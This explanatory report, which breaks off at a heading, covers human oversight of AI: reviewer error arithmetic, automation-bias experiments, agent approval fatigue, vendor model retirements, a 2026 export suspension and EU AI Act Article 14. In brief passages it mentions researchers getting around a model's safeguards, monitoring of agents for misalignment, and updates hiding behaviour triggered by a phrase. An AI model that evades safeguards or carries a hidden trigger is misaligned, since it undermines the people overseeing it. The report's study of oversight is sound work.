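A person can review a system's work before or after it takes effect, and one case at a time or in bulk. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes several forms of oversight.

| Form | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Accepts or rejects every output before it takes effect | Takes time for every case and can become routine |
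| Monitoring | Watches the system run and steps in when necessary | The person may have to react quickly after a long uneventful period |
| Review of samples or totals | Looks at many past outputs together | Usually finds errors only after they have taken effect |
| Review after a complaint | Re-examines a case that somebody disputes | Misses errors that nobody notices or reports |

Some errors are visible only across many cases. Suppose a lender's network approves 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women with similar records. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, so an employee who reviews cases one at a time may never notice the difference.

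*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, real-time oversight may involve a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for a rise in the error rate and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an official may use patients' reports to require retraining. The designer and the official can compare outputs with results without understanding the weights, but they act too late for the patients already affected.

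### What 83 hours of review achieve

Checking 10,000 cases for 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, or one day's work for more than ten full-time employees. Suppose the system gets 2 per cent of these cases, or 200, wrong. The reviewers catch half of the errors but wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs. They correct 100 errors and create 98 new ones, so the number of errors falls only from 200 to 198.

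The number of errors after a review is

N[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f]

where N is the number of cases, p the share the system gets wrong, c the share of errors the reviewers catch and f the share of correct outputs they wrongly reverse. The review reduces errors only if pc is larger than (1 − p)f. With the same reviewers, the result depends heavily on how good the system is:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
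|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 590 |
| 5% | 500 | 345 |
| 2% | 200 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 |

Human review that worked well with an early version of a model can do harm after the developer improves the model, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

The count treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. If the reviewers found 100 missed bleeds in brain scans and sent 98 healthy patients for a second look, most hospitals would consider the extra work worthwhile. A lender could also let its reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. Their mistakes would then cost the lender money but would not deprive a suitable applicant of a loan.

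Organisations often judge a review by how frequently people disagree with the system, but that is a poor measure of the review's quality. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time, according to EDPS. The officers may have approved them without thinking, but even a perfect reviewer would agree 98 per cent of the time with a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. An auditor has to check whether the 5 per cent of recommendations that the officers reversed were the system's errors.

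### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information that might contradict it. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

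| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so the gap in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice.

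Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did include a baseline. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy below the baseline.

Training doctors to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and published the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the chatbot's advice. One group received correct advice on six written cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. If the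 three flawed cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The physicians had no patient to examine or question, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the overseers often ignored the system, but this did not prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

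The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One decided without a model, one received grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and one received grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. They explained this difference to participants and warned that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

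Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

The grades still influenced participants. Those without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. People in this last group knew about the model's bias and could reject every recommendation, so they could have prevented the discrimination.

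Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that their intentions were part of the problem. They saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The models were random forests, not neural networks, and the study shows that oversight can fail even when a system comes with an explanation of each grade.

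In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people, participants followed the AI much more closely than those in the Commission's study did. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one racial group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The two studies had different participants, tasks and displays, so comparing them cannot show why the results differed. An employer would have to test its own staff to learn whether they tend to trust the system too much or too little.

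### When people improve the result

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The losses occurred mainly in decisions, such as classifying images or forecasting demand, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

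This fits the calculation above, in which the same reviewers help a poor system and harm a good one. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like today's chatbots. They also mostly measured average performance, while an overseer's main purpose may be to prevent a few very serious errors. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both the person and the AI as the most demanding goal of oversight. Catching the system's errors, or taking over when it fails, can be enough to reduce harm.

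Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that gave some physicians access to a large language model and others only the usual reference works. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76 per cent for those with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it, so those with access evidently failed to use much of the help it could have given them.

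Oversight worked better in a randomised trial with AMIE, a medical language model. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant made-up statements in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses. They identified most of these statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it.

The cardiologists could often check a statement against the patient's records. In one case, AMIE reported a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention. When a cardiologist asked about such a statement, AMIE would correct itself. Many of the made-up statements were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The trial therefore supports review by people who know the field and have the evidence, but it does not show that they would catch subtle errors of judgment as often.

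### Watching software agents

Someone overseeing an agent has to check the agent's actions as well as its final answer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work at least once a week (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result.

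The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but a test finds only the kinds of errors its author thought of. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and interviews cannot show how many errors they missed. But most were experienced programmers with good resources, so less expert users will probably find reviewing the code harder.

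Agents also ask for permission during a task, and users may approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They argue that prolonged use also weakens the skills overseers need, because people get less practice at doing and judging the work themselves. They propose but do not test remedies, including deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them maintain their own skills. Passi worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

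Permissions such as the £50 refund limit described above reduce the number of requests, which leaves the overseer more time for each.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car requested human help when it should have, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. This was one of several school-bus violations in Austin, Texas, that continued after the software recall described above. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published a preliminary account.

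At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

Another car passed the bus before the remote worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

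The remote worker could have kept the car where it was, so the failure probably lay in what the worker could see or how carefully they looked. The NTSB's account does not explain why the worker gave that answer, and the agency is still investigating. The car had correctly stopped, and the worker's answer led it to make an error, much as the reviewers introduced errors by reversing 98 correct outputs.

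Waymo could have guarded against such a mistake by requiring a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. A wrong "No" could put a child in danger, which is worse than the delay caused by a wrong "Yes".

### Better screens and more time

Overseers need a screen that shows them what they have to check, but a more detailed explanation of the system's output does not necessarily help, and a persuasive one can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, cited by the EDPS, wrong antidepressant recommendations made the clinicians less accurate when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's chain of thought did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.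 The cardiologists could check the patient's own records, which are more direct evidence.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists what they needed from such a screen. In four workshops, participants checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear description of their role, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not measure whether a screen with these features would help people catch more errors.

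The order in which people see information may matter more than the amount. If overseers judge a case before they see the system's output, the output cannot influence that first judgment. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think about a case first seems to partly counter the system's influence, but also makes them like the system less. It also takes longer, so an operator could hardly do it for all 10,000 cases.

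### Referring the doubtful cases

An operator can give reviewers more time per case by sending them only the cases in which the system is least certain. Suppose the 1,000 least certain of the 10,000 cases contain 120 of the 200 errors. Spending five minutes on each of these takes the same 83 hours as spending 30 seconds on every case. If the extra time lets reviewers catch three-quarters of those 120 errors, and they still wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the correct outputs they review, they correct 90 errors and create about nine. That leaves 119 errors, compared with 198 when they checked every case.

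Conformal prediction is one way to choose which cases a person reviews. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person picks from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made the combined decisions of person and system more accurate on certain tasks. The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used to set up the method, so it may fail when the cases change.

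In the example, 80 errors are in cases that nobody reviews because the system was confident. The pneumonia networks described above might have rated asthma patients as low risk with high confidence. An operator therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases that the system does not refer for review.

### Test errors and second reviewers

An operator seldom knows what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by mixing known errors into the cases they review. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the method to keep people alert, but gives no figures on how well it works.

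If reviewers catch 50 of 100 inserted errors, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. The operator also has to include cases that it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. The results apply only to errors like the inserted ones, so they do not measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to insert. The operator must make sure that a test case cannot trigger a real payment or treatment.

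According to the EDPS, research has shown that experiencing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias in the résumé-screening experiment fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations.

A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose two people, each as accurate as the reviewers in the first example, independently check all 10,000 cases.

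| Rule | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Either of two reviewers can reverse an output | 150 | 195 | 245 |
| Both reviewers must agree to reverse it | 50 | 1 | 151 |

Letting either reviewer reverse an output catches the most errors, but mistaken reversals bring the total above the 200 errors the system made. Requiring both to agree on a reversal works much better here, because two independent reviewers rarely make the same mistaken reversal. That rule would be a poor one for brain scans, where missing a bleed is far worse than a false alarm.

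The second reviewer needs to check only the 198 outputs that the first wants to reverse. This would take less than two hours and, in theory, give the same result as the last row of the table. But the second reviewer should not know the first one's opinion, because it may influence their own. Two colleagues with the same training and the same screen will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller than in the table.

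### Authority to refuse

None of these measures helps if employees believe they are not really allowed to disagree with the system. In the Polish job centres, some managers discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Participants in the Commission's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An operator can put the grounds for a reversal in writing and let employees act on them without a manager's approval. Its targets also have to leave enough time for review, since an employee who must close 100 cases an hour has only 36 seconds for each.

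Holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can have the opposite effect. If employees have to write a report when they reject an output but not when they accept one, they may let through decisions they believe are wrong. The operator could also ask them to explain a random share of their approvals, so that agreeing with the system is not always easier.

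## What can an operator do when another company controls the model?

If another company holds the weights, a reviewer can reverse an individual decision, but only that company can correct the model itself. The company can also replace or withdraw the model. The operator can usually still filter and log its own use, and it can prepare for a change by keeping good tests and another way to do the work.

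### Three arrangements

Many operators use a model over the internet through an API. Others buy a product with a built-in model, such as a recruitment tool. The product's vendor often rents that model from a developer, so the operator depends on two companies. Still others run an open-weight model on their own machines.

| Power | Model reached over the internet | Vendor's product with the model inside | Open weights on the operator's machines |
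|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The developer; the operator only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | The vendor or the developer behind it | The operator, if it has the staff and examples |
| Filter | The operator on its own traffic, the developer on everyone's | Mostly the vendor; the operator within the product's settings | The operator, which has to supply the filters |
| Stop | Either company | The operator, the vendor or the developer | The operator |
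| Log | Each company on its own side | Mostly the vendor; the operator gets what the product exports | The operator |
| Choose the version | The operator, among those still on offer | Usually the vendor | The operator, for as long as it keeps the files |
| See internal records | The developer; the operator may get the probabilities of tokens | At most the vendor or developer | The operator, as unexplained numbers |

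The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a small example from 2025. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC needed Anthropic and its partners to arrange access that suited its work.

### Pinning a version

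An operator pins a version by requesting one exact release by name. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is a single release, while chat-latest refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and switched it to new models on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

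Pinning a model version does not freeze the software around its weights. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software prepared images for them, without changing the models' names. The company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

An operator can also lose some settings when it moves to a new version. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or report token probabilities. An operator that used those probabilities to pick doubtful cases for review would need another method. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed in the API version of 21 October 2026. OpenAI also monitors Astra's agent work for misalignment and may stop a conversation for review.

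Buyers of a finished product have less choice. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that, with GPT-5.5, all Enterprise and Edu workspaces in ChatGPT automatically use the newest models, though customers can turn on some older ones for a limited transition period. Companies that used GPT-4o in ChatGPT lost it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that it remained available through the API. It is due to shut down there eleven months after its removal from ChatGPT.

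### Retirement notices

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. An August 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave a minimum of six months, subject to a footnote.

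| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its list of November 2026 has no shutdown date for GPT-5.5 itself.

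Sixty days is not long for an operator that checks results by hand, since the 980-case check described above would take 49 days. The operator may also miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions they run.

Once the company that controls a model shuts it down, requests to the model fail. This can also affect the operator's customers. Make, which sells software that links other programs into automatic workflows, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model.

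OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, so an operator cannot keep a model available by fine-tuning it. The company is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. An operator should therefore keep its training examples, which it may be able to use with another model.

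An operator may still have some access to a model after the company retires it. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity, and Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 on request but has not promised to do the same for every later model.

### How much an update changes

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates of language models that grade essays and found that every update made the model noticeably stricter or more lenient. In four of the five, agreement between graders also changed, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. It rose by 0.025 to 0.059 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, and fell by 0.090 to 0.128 with the next update. An operator therefore cannot predict the next change from the last one. If a shop uses a model to score complaints and escalates those above 60, it will escalate a different share of them once an update makes the model stricter or more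 lenient.

When an API name can point to more than one version of a model, the behaviour behind that name can change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

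The evidence for unannounced changes to pinned versions is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs with a dated GPT-4o release in May 2026 and eight more in June. One measure of the model's behaviour as an evaluator averaged 1.18 in the May runs and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight zeros. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper tentatively attributes this to a change in the infrastructure, but random word choice would explain a single failure just as well.

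### What to test after a forced change

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how far a new version departs from the old one:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. D is the share of requests for which the two versions do different things. In the retraining example above, the new version changed 500 of 10,000 decisions, so D was 0.05 although accuracy rose by only one percentage point. D does not count changes within an outcome. If both versions answer a tax question but the second gives the wrong rate, the request adds nothing to D, so the operator also has to score the answers.

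Part of D may be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes 2023 research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases when asked again. A D of 0.05 could therefore mean very little for a chatbot. To find out, the operator has to run the old version twice on the same cases before the shutdown.

It would save time to test only the cases most likely to break. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which covers updates of the Qwen and Llama models, found no warning sign that works everywhere, as its title states. The operator therefore needs a broad set of tests:

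- Errors that somebody has already corrected, together with recent cases that no earlier test has used.
- Every rule in the system prompt, including what the model must refuse.
- Output formats and tool calls. In *Test Before You Deploy*, one Claude version wrote JavaScript when the request was for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data.
- Thresholds and filters, because the new version's scores may run higher or lower.
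- Results for small groups, which an average can hide.
- The work of human reviewers, who have learned the old version's mistakes.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies, rates updates that change both the model and the prompt as the riskiest kind. If a new error appears, nobody can tell which change caused it. The operator should first run the new model with the old prompt, then adjust the prompt and test again. The guide also recommends running such tests continuously, since ordinary monitoring of errors and response times will not reveal, for example, that a travel assistant no longer follows an instruction to list non-stop flights first.

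### The suspension of June 2026

An operator can prepare for an announced retirement, but in June 2026 a government order removed two models without notice. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the company had no way to check its users' nationality.

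The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. Operators had no part in this argument and could not keep the models running.

In late June the government let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait until those platforms also restored access.

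Fable 5 came back with new filters, which Anthropic acknowledged might flag more harmless requests. ITPro reports that users who tried techniques like Amazon's would get a less capable model. An operator that does security work therefore had to test the restored service as if it were a new version.

The suspension was a mild test because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few operators can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A similar order against a widely used older model would cause far more disruption. Future orders may also treat users differently by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for this.

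### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's model?

The US Department of Defense had a fourth arrangement, in which a closed model runs on the customer's own systems. In a contract dispute, the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and in early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The lawsuit that followed produced sworn statements on whether a vendor can interfere with a model it has already delivered.

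Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, declared on 17 March that Anthropic's leadership was reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, declared that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the department's prompts. The model does not change on its own. Anthropic can only supply a newly trained replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it.

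At a hearing in March, the government did not dispute that Anthropic lacks this access. S&P Global reported that the government also conceded it had no evidence that the company could update the model without the department's consent, but said an audit was under way. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told a federal appeals court in Washington it had no "kill switch" for deployed models. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and treated the company's lack of access as undisputed.

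The separation also limited Anthropic, which had banned surveillance and autonomous weapons in the contract but had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

Michael's remaining concern, a harmful update, applies to any supplier. The court noted that many vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but it found no reason to think Anthropic would. The department's tests use prompts that resemble real tasks, so they could miss a behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase, as in the fine-tuning experiment described above. The department can reject a new version, but it must then keep the old one, with its known errors, or change supplier.

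The Pentagon chose to change suppliers and allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take part of their workers' tips. It had also said that shops could refuse cash, which a city law forbids, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

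Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers from New York City's chatbot were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Officials first changed the web page, where THE CITY (2024) found a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but the chatbot still encouraged illegal behaviour. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officials later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

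The warning left business owners to check the chatbot's answers, although they had come to it because they did not know the rules. The city could have switched it off at any time without asking Microsoft, but did so only after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office and looked for savings. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. It was gone by 4 February 2026, more than 22 months after the first reports.

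Dependence on a vendor explains little of this delay. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found poor project management and contract oversight in MyCity, the $100 million programme that included the chatbot, though the finding concerns the programme as a whole.

### What a contract can secure

Standard terms favour the vendor. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, quotes Anthropic's terms, which let the company suspend access when the law prohibits the service and exclude liability for any resulting loss. A customer with a large order may be able to negotiate, but a small firm buying a standard product usually cannot. The small firm should at least avoid promising its own customers better service than its supplier has promised.

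A notice period should match the time the operator needs to switch models. If checking cases takes 49 days, adjusting the prompts and testing again takes 30, and a staged release takes 14, the operator needs 93 days, a month more than Anthropic's minimum. A longer period will probably cost extra, because keeping an old model running uses servers that the vendor wants for new ones. No notice clause would have helped against the June order.

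A clause on logs should cover the records listed above for the disputed refund and set how long the vendor keeps them. Longer storage costs more and adds to the privacy risk. The vendor may also have its own requirements. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards.

Correction times are harder to agree on, because a vendor cannot guarantee that retraining will fix an error within two weeks without causing others. But it can commit to steps it controls. A contract might give the vendor one day to acknowledge a report, three to reproduce the error and seven to supply a filter or restore the previous version. The operator would still have to wait for a lasting correction, but would know when to switch to an alternative.

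### A second supplier or a manual fallback

A second supplier helps if the first one withdraws its model, raises its price or leaves an error uncorrected. The operator has to write and test a separate prompt for each model, agree two contracts and repeat its tests whenever either model changes. It should also send the second model some real work, perhaps one case in twenty, because a backup that nobody has used for a year may not work.

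The two suppliers need to be independent. Their products may contain the same model, and both would fail if its developer withdrew it. An order covering every American developer would also stop two American suppliers at once. Mondaq's article also suggests using older models, which governments are less likely to restrict. This costs little, but developers will retire those models sooner.

An operator can fall back on manual decisions without relying on any supplier, but trained staff are expensive. If a lender receives 400 applications a day and an officer needs 15 minutes for each, deciding them all takes 100 hours, or more than 12 full-time officers. A lender that keeps only three officers can decide 96 a day, so after 15 working days without its model, 4,560 applicants would be waiting. Some insurance policies cover business interruption, but those applicants would still need decisions.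 The lender can reduce the harm by choosing in advance which applications to handle first and by giving the officers regular cases to keep them in practice.

### What open weights change

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep one version for years, and no vendor can retire it or switch it off. The operator can also retrain the model when it chooses, and record the network's internal states for a probe like the one Anthropic uses as a filter.

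An operator that runs the model itself has to pay for everything the vendor used to do. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, before it processes any text, so it needs several specialised processors or one with an unusually large memory. The operator also needs engineers to run the model, security to protect it, and its own filters and tests. If the model has a serious flaw, the developer may publish a better version, but the operator has to find out about it and install it.

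None of this makes the model's reasons readable, because the weights are still unlabeled and most of them contribute to many decisions. To find out whether a career break caused a refusal, the lender would still have to rerun the application with that entry changed. But it could use the exact version that made the decision, even years later, when a vendor might have retired it.

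## What does the law require, and where does it leave errors uncorrected?

European Union law requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk AI system, but it seldom requires anyone to correct an error in the model's weights. A loan applicant may therefore win a challenge to a decision while the model keeps making the same mistake with others. A lender with its own copy of the model can retrain it, but may then take on the legal duties of the company that built the system.

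### What Article 14 requires for overseers

The EU AI Act applies its most detailed rules to high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five abilities the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | Is it possible if nobody can read the weights? |
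|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Partly; tests show how often it fails on known kinds of case, but can miss other failures |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Yes, but awareness may not prevent over-reliance |
| Interpret its output correctly | Partly; an overseer can learn what a score means, but not why a case received it |
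| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Yes, given the authority and enough time |
| Intervene, or halt it in a safe state | Yes, if there is a safe state and the control reaches everything the system has started |

Suppose a credit network estimates an applicant's risk of default at 12 per cent. If about 12 in 100 past applicants with that score defaulted, the overseer can interpret the figure correctly without knowing the network's weights. But the overseer cannot tell from the figure whether the network has treated parental leave as unemployment. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which allows for systems whose tools are poor.

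The non-binding guide by AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, goes further and calls for a design that lets people interpret the system's reasoning mechanisms as well as its results. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks. More practically, the guide also says that the less a person can oversee a system, the more checks and the stricter governance it needs. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports that the researcher Cornelia Kutterer expects overseers to be difficult to train if they cannot understand how a system decides. Kutterer adds that the Act may lead developers to study the problem.

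A provider can make overseers aware of over-reliance with a warning and some training. But in the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders, described above, participants knew about the model's bias and still discriminated.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight by how far a person can affect the result, using a route planner as an example. If the planner offers one route, the driver can only accept or reject it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If it offers several, the driver makes the final choice. In the third arrangement, the planner and the driver exchange questions and answers as often as necessary, and the result may be a suggestion to take the train. Chiodo and colleagues consider this the most reliable arrangement because the person can notice a problem before the final output. A system can meet Article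 14 without this exchange, since a power to reject outputs and a stop button may be enough.

None of the five abilities listed in Article 14 includes changing the model, so an overseer who reverses a wrong refusal has done what the article provides for.

### How the Act divides the work

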